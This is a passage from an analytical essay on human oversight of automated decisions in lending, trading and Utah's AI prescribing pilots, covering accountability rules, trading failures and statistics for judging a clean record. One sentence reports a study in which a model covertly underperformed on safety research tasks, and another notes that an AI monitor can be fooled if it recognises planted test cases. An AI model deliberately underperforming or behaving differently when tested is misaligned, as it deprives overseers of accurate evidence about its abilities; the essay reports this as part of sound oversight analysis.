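Some authorities ask for more human judgement than the FSB does. When banks use statistical models to grade borrowers for capital purposes, EU law requires them to supplement the models with human judgement and have people review the grades. In its work on machine learning, the European Banking Authority, which helps make supervision consistent across the EU, adds that the people involved should understand the model, and advises banks against complexity that does not significantly improve predictions. A British manager might defend an opaque model by its results, but a European bank would also have to show that its staff could interpret it.

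In India, a committee set up by the central bank recommended in August 2025 that AI should support human decisions and defer to human judgement. It did not make this conditional on AI performing worse than people. That is close to a permanent requirement, though deferring to human judgement could mean only that an officer can override the AI, not that an officer must approve every decision.

American guidance has concentrated on models. In a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve told banks to test their models, keep monitoring them, and expose them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who were independent enough to be objective and had enough standing to get a model changed. The letter held boards and senior management responsible for the whole process, but the United States has no general equivalent of the British statements of responsibilities.

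SR 26-2 replaced that letter in April 2026 and does not cover generative or agentic AI. At an American bank, it could apply to a conventional program that scores credit applicants but not to a language model that reads their bank statements and writes the refusals. The bank would have to obey credit law with either system. But its managers would have less guidance on the language model, which is harder to test, and if the model went wrong, it would be difficult to say what they had neglected.

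### Lasting accountability, optional decisions

If the lender's model became better than its officers, the Senior Managers Regime would stay the same. A senior manager answers for an area of the business because someone has to choose its methods, set limits and fix what goes wrong, and a more accurate model does not remove those tasks. But the need for an officer to approve individual loans could shrink or disappear, because the British regulators and the FSB mostly tie human approval to risk.

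Financial regulation makes human accountability a lasting requirement but mostly leaves firms free to let machines decide individual cases. Defenders of human authority often conflate this accountability with making the decisions. Thousands of managers in finance already answer for decisions that machines made, which is useful evidence against the claim that people can answer only for decisions made by a person.

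However, the regime was built for a different purpose from the one moral philosophers usually have in mind. It makes managers account to the regulator, which is the "forum" in Bovens's terms. The plumber whom the lender wrongly refuses cannot require the credit director to explain the decision to him. If he is owed an explanation, the regime by itself does not provide it.

Banking mistakes are also easier to repair than a wrongful prison sentence, so the financial model offers weaker support for automating decisions whose harm can't be undone.

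These requirements may not stay in law. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that a bill before the House of Lords would remove the more prescriptive parts of the regime from the statute. Firms might welcome less paperwork, but a regulator needs a clear record of who was responsible for a model to prove anything about that person.

### Reasonable steps with a model nobody understands

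Suppose the lender buys a model so complex that neither its maker nor the credit director can say why it refused a particular applicant. The duty to take reasonable steps could then become worthless in two ways. The director might say there was nothing more to do because nobody could have understood the model. Or the regulator might treat every bad result as proof of carelessness, which would make the director liable for bad luck.

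The TSB case suggests a better reading, because the PRA faulted Abarca for accepting assurances that he could have checked, not for failing to understand the platform's code. A credit director who doesn't understand a model's inner workings can still test it on past applications, restrict the loans it may decide, and make sure that the lender can switch it off and carry on without it.

The director can also keep checking once the model is in use. The lender refuses about 3,000 people a month, and if ten of each day's 150 refusals are mistakes, 200 of the 3,000 are. An officer could re-examine 600 refusals chosen at random. At 15 minutes each this would take 150 hours, a little less than one officer's month, and would turn up about 40 mistakes if the officer recognised them all. If the model got worse and the figure rose to 80, the director would know that something was wrong without knowing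 what had changed inside it. (Granting a few of the proposed refusals at random would give firmer evidence.)

This becomes harder if the model changes between checks. Mills points out that testing a model once, before use, works poorly for systems whose behaviour drifts, and wants firms to monitor them for as long as they are in use. If the maker can update the model overnight, last month's 600 files describe a model that the lender no longer has. A reasonable director would insist on being told about updates and would test each new version before the firm used it.

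A lender could have a second AI system monitor the first, but then the director has two systems they can't follow. The director could test the second system by mixing 100 applications with known errors into its work and counting how many it reports. If it reports 92, that is good evidence about errors of those kinds. The result is much weaker evidence about kinds of error that nobody thought to include, and it is hardly evidence of anything if the second system can tell the planted applications from real ones.

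Even a careful director sees only their own firm's decisions. Suppose ten lenders buy the same model and it underestimates the incomes of childminders. Each lender refuses only a handful of them a month, too few to stand out in a sample, and each director can say that their results look like everyone else's. A childminder who applies to all ten lenders is refused by all of them, though perhaps no director has been careless. Mills recognises the general problem and argues that the FCA needs to monitor patterns across firms. He also wants the authorities to keep coordinating through bodies such as the AI Consortium, which the Bank of England and the FCA run with the industry. These are tasks for the regulator, because making directors personally accountable doesn't let them see other lenders' files.

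If a firm can't confidently test, limit or stop a model, the reasonable step is not to use it. The manager's duty keeps its meaning in such a case only if regulators are willing to treat deploying the model as the failure. That may be difficult, because they judge a manager by what someone in the same position could reasonably be expected to do. If most lenders come to rely on models that nobody can check, a director who does the same will appear to meet that standard.

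The regulators could resist this by publishing minimum checks before the habit spreads. Firms told Mills that they wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps. So far they have the FCA's October examples, which the FCA calls "illustrative, non-exhaustive", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes. Each director therefore has to decide how many refusals to re-examine, and finds out only after something has gone wrong whether the regulator thinks it was enough.

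## Which lending and trading decisions are already left to machines, and what is reserved for people?

Trading firms have spent longer than most lenders working out what counts as proper control of automated decisions. On a stock exchange, software often chooses when to place an order, at what price and for how many shares, without a person seeing the order first. Many lenders also let software decide small, standard loan applications, but their legal duties differ from those of trading firms when the software refuses someone.

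### Why nobody approves each order

A pension fund that wants to sell 500,000 shares rarely offers them all at once, because such a large sale would push the price down. Its broker's program splits the sale into small orders and spreads them over the day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets standards for firms that trade by algorithm, calls such a program an order execution algorithm. The fund's manager still chose to sell, whereas an investment decision algorithm itself chooses what to buy or sell.

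Speed made it impractical for a person to approve each order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, noted that trading programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. A person who spent five seconds on each would need about 83 minutes to check 1,000 orders. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC also calculated that a faulty program repeatedly ordering 300 shares at $20 a share could place 120,000 orders, worth $720 million, if nobody noticed for two minutes.

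Trading firms stopped having people approve orders because approval was too slow, and nobody first had to show that the programs made better decisions than traders did.

Some firms still have a trader authorise orders that a program has drawn up. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the supervision of EU markets, says this is still algorithmic trading if the program set the price, timing or size. The trader's approval therefore doesn't exempt the firm from the rules on testing and limits.

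### What people decide instead

Some American brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks, a practice called naked access. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* ended it in 2011. Brokers must now have controls designed to reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would break a pre-set credit or capital limit, or looks like a mistake or a duplicate. The broker must generally control these checks directly and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

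The European standards give people more specific jobs.

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Runs in a separate test environment | Someone chosen by senior management authorises the program and any substantial update |
| Each order | Blocks orders beyond set prices, values or volumes | The firm sets the limits |
| During trading | Raises an alert within five seconds of a problem | The trader in charge and an independent risk team watch and respond |
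| After a set number of repeated executions | Switches itself off | A designated member of staff decides whether to switch it back on |
| In an emergency | Cancels any or all unfilled orders on command, which the rules call "kill functionality" | Staff decide when to use it |
| Every year | Undergoes tests at twice its busiest recent volume | Risk staff write a report on the systems and senior managers approve it |

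Under these standards, software can stop trading by itself, but a person has to restart it. This makes sense when a firm would miss only a few trades if the software stopped by mistake but could go bankrupt if it wrongly kept trading.

The standards also limit what an individual trader can decide. ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader but let them proceed, from hard blocks, which a trader can't override. A firm can send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for that specific trade, after risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. People still have authority because they set the limits, but they exercise it through rules that take the decision on an individual order away from the trader.

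### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its program SMARS took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

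Knight's new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and no colleague checked the work.

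At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff didn't generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

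Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop new orders. The monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to fix the fault while SMARS was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

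Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

A person approving customers' orders would not have prevented Knight's faulty trading, because all 212 orders were genuine. A person approving the smaller orders that SMARS, Knight's order router, generated from them would soon have noticed the repeats, but would also have delayed all of Knight's legitimate trading, every day, to catch one fault. At one order a second, approving 4 million would take 46 days of nonstop work. Software could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no such control.

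People could have helped more at other points. The SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses, and that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight's staff watched the problem and worked on it throughout, but they had no instruction to disconnect the system before looking for the cause.

### Citigroup, May 2022

At Citigroup, a person approved the faulty trade twice. On 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader at the bank's London arm wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. A tool that could have built the basket wasn't working, so the trader typed the order in directly. At 08:54, according to the FCA's final notice of May 2024, the trader entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the value in dollars. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349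 companies.

The trader looked at one box on the screen that should have revealed the mistake. Its data feed was down, so the system multiplied 58 million units by a default price of −1 instead of $7,684.40. The box displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading to the end. Hard blocks still stopped $248 billion of the order. A second window showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

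The trading system blocked another $7 billion. An algorithm then began selling the remaining $189 billion in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day. As it sold, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion.

At 09:07 the trader checked a separate risk display, which should have shown that the desk stood to gain from rising prices but instead showed a large and fast-growing position the other way. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European indices had briefly dropped. The bank lost $48 million.

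Two teams were supposed to monitor such trades. One was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts it received about oversized orders. The other team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and its warning email went out 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

The PRA found that traders could click through the warnings "with ease", and said it had repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were poor. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

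A second approver who read the last window carefully should have stopped the sale, because $196 billion is more than 3,000 times $58 million. But the trader had the same figure on screen, and a colleague expecting a routine trade on a quiet holiday might also have clicked "OK".

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and London added one eleven days after the error. Such limits still need people to maintain them. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, Citigroup raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%, and two years later nobody had reviewed the change.

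The trader caught the error because a display didn't use the faulty data. It also helped that the algorithm was selling slowly and had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled. For a human check to work, the checker needs information that the mistake hasn't affected and enough time to use it.

Firms still differ in how well they run these controls. An FCA review, dated to August 2025 in Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, found that every firm it examined checked orders before sending them. But some had not clearly recorded who was in charge of the checks, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*.

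One firm's limits also can't stop AI agents at many firms from all selling in response to the same news. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, asks whether markets need their own kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash.

### Reasons for a refusal

American law lets a lender's software refuse an applicant without human involvement, but the lender has to say why. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

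The lender could find its reasons for refusing the self-employed plumber, whose 11% risk is above its limit, by changing one fact at a time and running the model again. His risk would fall to 7.5% with a longer trading record, but only to 10.4% with a smaller credit-card balance. The main reason is therefore his short trading record, and the letter should say so. Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method, and different methods can produce different reasons when facts interact, for example if a large card balance raises risk only for people with short trading records.

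In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, told lenders that having a model too complex to understand did not excuse giving vague reasons for denying credit. The bureau can withdraw its guidance, and it withdrew dozens of documents in 2025, but lenders would still have to give reasons because an act of Congress requires it.

The duty to tell rejected applicants why they were refused limits which models a lender can use, but it does not reserve any decision for a person. Software can refuse 150 applicants a day and write all 150 letters. A rejected applicant learns what counted against him and can correct it if it is wrong, but this duty gives him no right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

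### A new right to human review

European consumers now have that right under Article 18 of the European Union's consumer credit directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which has applied since 20 November 2026. The directive works through national laws, and Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France, Slovakia and Denmark among the countries that have fully adopted them.

The right applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which, even after the SCHUFA ruling, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the lender operated in France, its applicants would have the right even when an officer had carefully considered every file.

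The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses someone must tell them that it used automated processing, that they have a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

If 32 of the 150 people refused each day ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 16 hours, a full day's work for two of the lender's five officers. Article 18 would still allow the model to make all 500 initial decisions.

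But the same article limits the reviewer's freedom, because a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. An officer can't lend to the plumber out of sympathy alone, but can accept his signed contracts for the next year as evidence of income and assess him again.

The directive doesn't specify how long a review should take or how independent of the model the reviewer must be. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, doubts that these safeguards will help consumers much. A lender could technically comply by having an officer run the same model on the same file and confirm the answer. How many refusals reviewers reverse, and how those loans turn out, would show whether the right is working.

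### Experiments with human and machine lenders

Whether loan officers should do more than review complaints depends partly on how well they lend. *Rise of the Machines*, by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, reports an experiment that randomly assigned car loan applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. These differences are relative, so if 10% of the human underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the algorithm's would have. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on riskier and more complicated ones, which a lender might be tempted to pass to people.

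In *Machine + Man* (2020), Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta describe an experiment with a company that supplied a credit model to businesses. They randomly gave some users a slider for adjusting the model's output. The adjustments improved lending outcomes, which suggests that the users had useful information that the model lacked.

Jansen and colleagues' experiment compared human underwriting with an algorithm, while Costello and colleagues' compared a fixed model with an adjustable one, so both results could hold at the same lender. For example, officers who wrongly refuse 5% of applicants when working alone might still improve a model that wrongly refuses 2%, by making small adjustments that bring its rate down to 1.8%.

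People's knowledge and incentives matter too. A business that sells on credit may know that a customer has just lost its biggest contract, and it bears the loss if that customer doesn't pay. An underwriter at a car-loan company may have little information beyond the application and may face pressure to approve loans. The lender's officers are more like the underwriter, unless they have time to call employers and accountants.

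Other research supports both explanations. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), by Will Dobbie and colleagues, found that loan examiners at a British high-cost lender were biased against immigrants and older applicants when judged by long-run profit. They showed no sign of bias by the short-term measure the firm rewarded, so better incentives might have improved their decisions without a machine. *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), by Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang, reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company. People improved on the machine's decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and an explanation of the machine's recommendation. These studies, too, tested older models.

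The lender could find out by randomly dividing its applications between the officers, the model, and the model with a slider. It should compare profit per application, because default rates can mislead. Suppose the officers and the model each get 3,300 applications. The officers make 2,000 loans, the model makes 2,300, and 4% of each group's loans default, so 288 more of the model's loans are repaid. If the lender makes £800 on a repaid loan and loses £9,200 on a default, it earns £800,000 from the officers' loans and £920,000 from the model's.

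The comparison does not require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, because it counts each refusal as earning nothing. But it measures the benefit to the lender, so a loan counts as a success even if the borrower skipped meals to repay it.

### Slower, rarer and graver decisions

Some of what trading firms learned applies almost anywhere. A welfare agency, for example, can have a second person check a software update and tell staff in advance when to switch a system off. It can also limit how many claims its software may reject before a named official has to look.

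A parole board may have weeks to consider a prisoner, so the argument that people are too slow to decide doesn't apply to parole. If we want a machine to decide parole, we need evidence that it does so better or more fairly than people, and the millions of trading orders machines place each day are not evidence of that.

Rare decisions are also harder to limit and test. A trading firm can set its limits using millions of past orders, and often learns within minutes that one was wrong. A board that hears 30 cases a year, and waits years to learn how each turned out, has much less evidence to work with.

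A kill switch is useful only if stopping is fairly safe. Even in trading, the European standards require firms to be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market. If a benefits agency switches off the system that pays rent support, families may miss their rent. The agency would need a fallback, such as continuing last month's payments until staff find the fault.

Who bears the loss also matters. Knight's error cost the firm $460 million, and its controls failed even though it had a strong reason to prevent such errors. An agency that wrongly accuses someone of fraud may lose very little, so it has less reason to invest in good controls.

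The biggest difference may be that wrong decisions about people often look normal. The lender usually refuses about 150 of its 500 daily applicants. If that number varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be about 10, so the lender could have the model stop after 190 refusals in a day with very few false alarms. This limit would catch a fault like Knight's, such as a bad update that made the model refuse nearly everyone. It would not catch a model that still refused about 150 people a day but had started choosing the wrong ones.

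## Can a machine's record justify giving it the final say?

Somebody has to check the decisions of the lender's model to learn whether it refuses the right people. If the checks keep finding nothing wrong, it becomes harder to justify having an officer approve each one. This is the argument for making human approval temporary. Officers first approve every decision, then review decisions after they take effect, and finally check only a sample. Each step depends on good results from the one before.

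A machine's good record addresses only objections about performance. For example, someone who thinks a judge must be able to stand trial would still object to a machine judge after ten million good verdicts.

### Handing over in steps

Some engineers already expect to reduce human oversight as they gain confidence in AI. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners about AI in software engineering. One, a consultant on underwater vehicles, wanted humans in the loop at the start and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human". Three others expected something similar. The sample was chosen for variety rather than to represent the industry, and these four were talking about software and vehicles, not decisions about people.

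Another of the 18, who develops software for planning airline crews' work, pointed out that airlines have relied on opaque optimisation programs for decades, even though thousands of crew members may wonder why they didn't get the schedule they wanted. In his view, what matters is to keep measuring the results.

Utah has set numbers for the steps. In 2026 the state began letting companies test software that renews or writes prescriptions, and agreed not to enforce some licensing rules against them. The table shows the steps for two of the companies, as described by the Utah Department of Commerce, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

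| | Legion | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Renews some psychiatric medicines | Prescribes acne creams and gels |
| Doctors review before the prescription goes out | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors then check | A random sample each month | At least 10% each month |
| Standard for moving on | Doctors agree with more than 98% of the first group and more than 99% of the second | Doctors agree with at least 95%, and the software misses no "hard stops", cases it must pass to a doctor |

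Legion's two stages work well together against common errors. If doctors disagreed with the software 3% of the time, the software would have about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second.

But agreement with doctors is an odd standard for software that might become better than they are. If doctors got 3% of renewals wrong and the software got none wrong, the two would agree 97% of the time, and the software would fail to meet the standard.

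### What a clean record proves

Surgeons faced a similar problem when some reported that no patient had died in a series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication can be possible even if it has not happened yet. They recommended the rule of three, a formula they credited to the statistician Hanley.

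Suppose each decision has the same chance p of a serious error, and the decisions are independent. The chance of n decisions in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we ask which p would make such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 decisions without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.0003. If the system then made five million decisions, a rate that high would mean 1,500 serious errors. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million error-free decisions, or 25 years for a lender that handles 10,000 applications a month.

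One of the engineers Bosch and colleagues interviewed works on driver assistance systems, where the target is one failure in 100 million hours. Proving that from a clean record alone would take about 300 million hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would need more than eight years to accumulate those hours.

The rule also shows how little the smaller Utah tests can prove about rare dangers. Suppose that ten of Nolla's first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, and the software catches all ten. Only those ten patients test whether it misses hard stops, so n is 10. The approximation 3/n is poor when n is this small, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate. Software that missed a quarter of its hard stops would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

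An upper bound on the error rate is different from a best estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire when people base later decisions on them. If we first treated every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, our average estimate after 10,000 decisions without an error would be about 0.0001, or 500 errors in five million decisions. Knowledge of how similar systems have failed could move that estimate up or down.

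### When past decisions are a poor guide

The calculation assumes that future decisions will be like past ones. The underwater consultant told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who gave a vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests, even though its earlier record was for a different task. In its next test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and a fail-safe shut it down.

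A company can also change its software after regulators have approved it, or extend it to new kinds of cases. The health law scholar Michelle Mello calls this "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Even an unchanged model may behave differently in use than in a test. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, found that the framing of a task affected how well one of its models performed.

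The assumption that errors are independent can also fail. Suppose the lender's model handles ordinary months well, and the main danger is a shock that makes it misjudge thousands of applicants at once. A year without a bad month then counts as 12 trials of that danger, not 120,000. The upper bound on the chance of a bad month is 22%, however many applications the lender processed.

#### Whose record is it?

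In Utah's first and best-known pilot, Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. After roughly three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But a doctor still had to authorise every prescription then, so this was a record of the software and the doctors together. Cases where doctors disagreed with the software are better evidence of how it would perform alone.

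Doctors disagreed with the software fairly often. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and TechTarget reports that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

It isn't obvious how many of these disagreements were errors. A doctor who asks for a blood test may be preventing serious harm or just being careful. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. The state welcomed the caution, but a patient who runs out of tablets while waiting for an unnecessary review might call it a failure. One of Bosch and colleagues' interviewees, who works on defence surveillance, said his customers "struggle to define" success for systems whose answers vary.

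The company has since claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the Utah broadcaster KUER published data in October showing that the software completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Reviewers had raised safety concerns about 13 renewals in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the software.

#### Errors that nobody reports

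Some failures take years to appear. A patient who stays on an unsuitable blood pressure drug may have a stroke long after the machine's test ends, and a borrower can default in the fourth year of a five-year loan. The lender never finds out about most of its wrongful refusals.

If only a share d of serious errors come to light, the upper bound on the error rate after n decisions with no known errors rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). Suppose one in ten applicants whom a lender wrongly refuses complains successfully. After 10,000 decisions and no successful complaints, the rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as 0.003, or 30 in 10,000. To calculate this bound, the lender needs to know d, which it can learn only by checking refusals where nobody complained.

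### When many firms use the same model

If ten lenders buy one model, they can't count its clean records as ten separate tests, because all ten copies share any fault that one lender's customers happened not to trigger. Applicants also lose the protection of a second opinion. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 2% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, about eight good applicants in a million will be refused by all three. If the lenders use the same model on the same information, all three will refuse the same 2%, or 20,000 in a million.

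A shared model can also lower the overall quality of decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring the highest-ranked remaining candidate on their lists. Each firm hires one person. A firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but produces the same list for both firms if both use it.

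Suppose the three candidates are worth £20,000, £10,000 and nothing to a firm. Evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard way to represent ranking errors, a firm's average gain is as follows.

| | The other firm uses the algorithm | The other firm uses its evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the algorithm | £12,358 | £12,766 |
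| This firm uses its evaluator | £12,288 | £12,415 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, each gets £12,358, less than the £12,415 each would get if both used their own evaluators. This is because the firm choosing second must take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent opinion.

The loss in this example is less than half a per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such losses can happen, but they did not prove that the losses are large or common. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that, in its model of a hiring market, using a common algorithm does not seem to put overall welfare at grave risk. However, the same people can be refused everywhere even when overall welfare holds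 up. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of exclusion from jobs.

Buying models from different suppliers may not do much to stop them making the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one time in three if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though some answers may have leaked into the training data.

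These were older models, but the pattern complicates the stepwise approach. As models improve, each lender has more reason to hand over its decisions, while the remaining errors may increasingly affect the same applicants. People share errors too, especially when the same bank trained them. A regulator would need to measure how often models share errors and how often people do before assuming that human lenders judge more independently.

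### The cost of waiting

Delay leads to more wrongful refusals, though it is often described as the cautious choice. The lender's officers wrongly refuse 25 people a day and its model would wrongly refuse 10, a difference of 300 a month. If the lender waited 25 years to collect three million decisions, it would wrongly refuse 90,000 more people than if it had used the model from the start.

Utah's Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care, and that automating routine renewals would free clinicians for harder cases. These are good reasons to run a trial, but they don't show that the software helps. After three months, the state's AI office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

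Waiting is worthwhile when it is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose the lender thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden fault, which would wrongly refuse an extra 2,000 people before anyone noticed. The expected harm is 200 wrongful refusals. If a two-week test were certain to find the fault and the delay caused 150 wrongful refusals, the lender should run it. A month-long test would cause 300, more than it could be expected to prevent. The answer would change if the fault could kill people, because those deaths would outweigh many refusals that the lender could later correct.

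### Did people ever pass such a test?

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools that practise medicine on their own must be held to very high standards, "just as humans are", and doubted that they could meet them. Doctors are given authority in steps, as they pass examinations and work under supervision. But nobody requires a new doctor to show, with 95% confidence, how rarely they will make a fatal prescribing error.

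Few people could meet such a standard even with a perfect record. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study averaged about 610 cases each, so for a typical judge who had made no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would still be about 0.5%, or one case in 200.

There are fair reasons to hold a machine to a higher standard than a loan officer. Thousands of people have done the officer's job, so we know a lot about how they tend to fail and can judge a new officer on more than a short record. An officer who misreads maternity pay also affects only the 100 applications they handle each day, while a model with the same fault affects all 500 of the lender's applications, and perhaps those of every other lender that uses it.

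Even so, the lender should measure both error rates the same way. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three is deliberately pessimistic, and that people who use it to compare options may end up mixing methods. Suppose the model and the officers make 10,000 decisions each, and the model makes no serious errors while the officers make two. If the lender compares the model's upper bound of 0.0003 with the officers' average of 0.0002, it will reject the model even though the model has the better record. The officers' upper bound is about 0.0006.

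### A fair handover test

The lender should write down what counts as a serious error before it sees any results. Refusing someone because of a stranger's debts would count, and so would granting a loan that the applicant's bank statements show they can't afford. Otherwise each side can later choose the definition that suits it.

The officers and the model should then decide the same applications without seeing each other's answers. The lender could act on one of the two answers at random, and outside assessors could judge both without knowing which came from the model. Doctronic's early results came from its own doctors. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes Mello's assessment of the Utah pilot's merits and drawbacks. Utah has since begun a review by volunteer clinicians, and in October it announced a network of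 outside evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

The lender needs to test separately for rare problems, such as mixed-up credit records. It could give the model 300 old files that each contain this problem, rather than wait for new cases. If the model caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate for files like these would be 1%. The lender should also check the results separately for groups such as self-employed applicants, because a model can do well on average and still do badly for a small group.

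A model that passes should have authority only over the kinds of loan it was tested on, and it should be retested after a substantial update. The credit director would still have to answer for the results. Utah's agreements leave patients' legal remedies in place, but Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, so those remedies may be hard to use.

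The test also needs an end date, when the lender must hand the decisions to the model, drop it or give a specific reason for more testing. Without an end date, a temporary requirement can last indefinitely because nobody has to justify continuing it. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase in August, seven months after it began, and having 9% of its recommendations in dispute was a reason to keep it there. Publishing such a reason lets people outside the company judge whether it is good enough.

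After the handover, checking a sample works much better for common errors than for rare ones. Suppose software writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of them contains a serious error, and doctors check 10%. They have a one in ten chance of catching each month's error, so on average they would find the first one after about ten months, when the software had made about ten serious errors. Complaints and pharmacists' reports might reveal the problem sooner. The company should decide in advance how many confirmed errors would send every prescription back to a doctor, which would work only if it still had enough doctors.

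## Does self-government require people to keep the final say?

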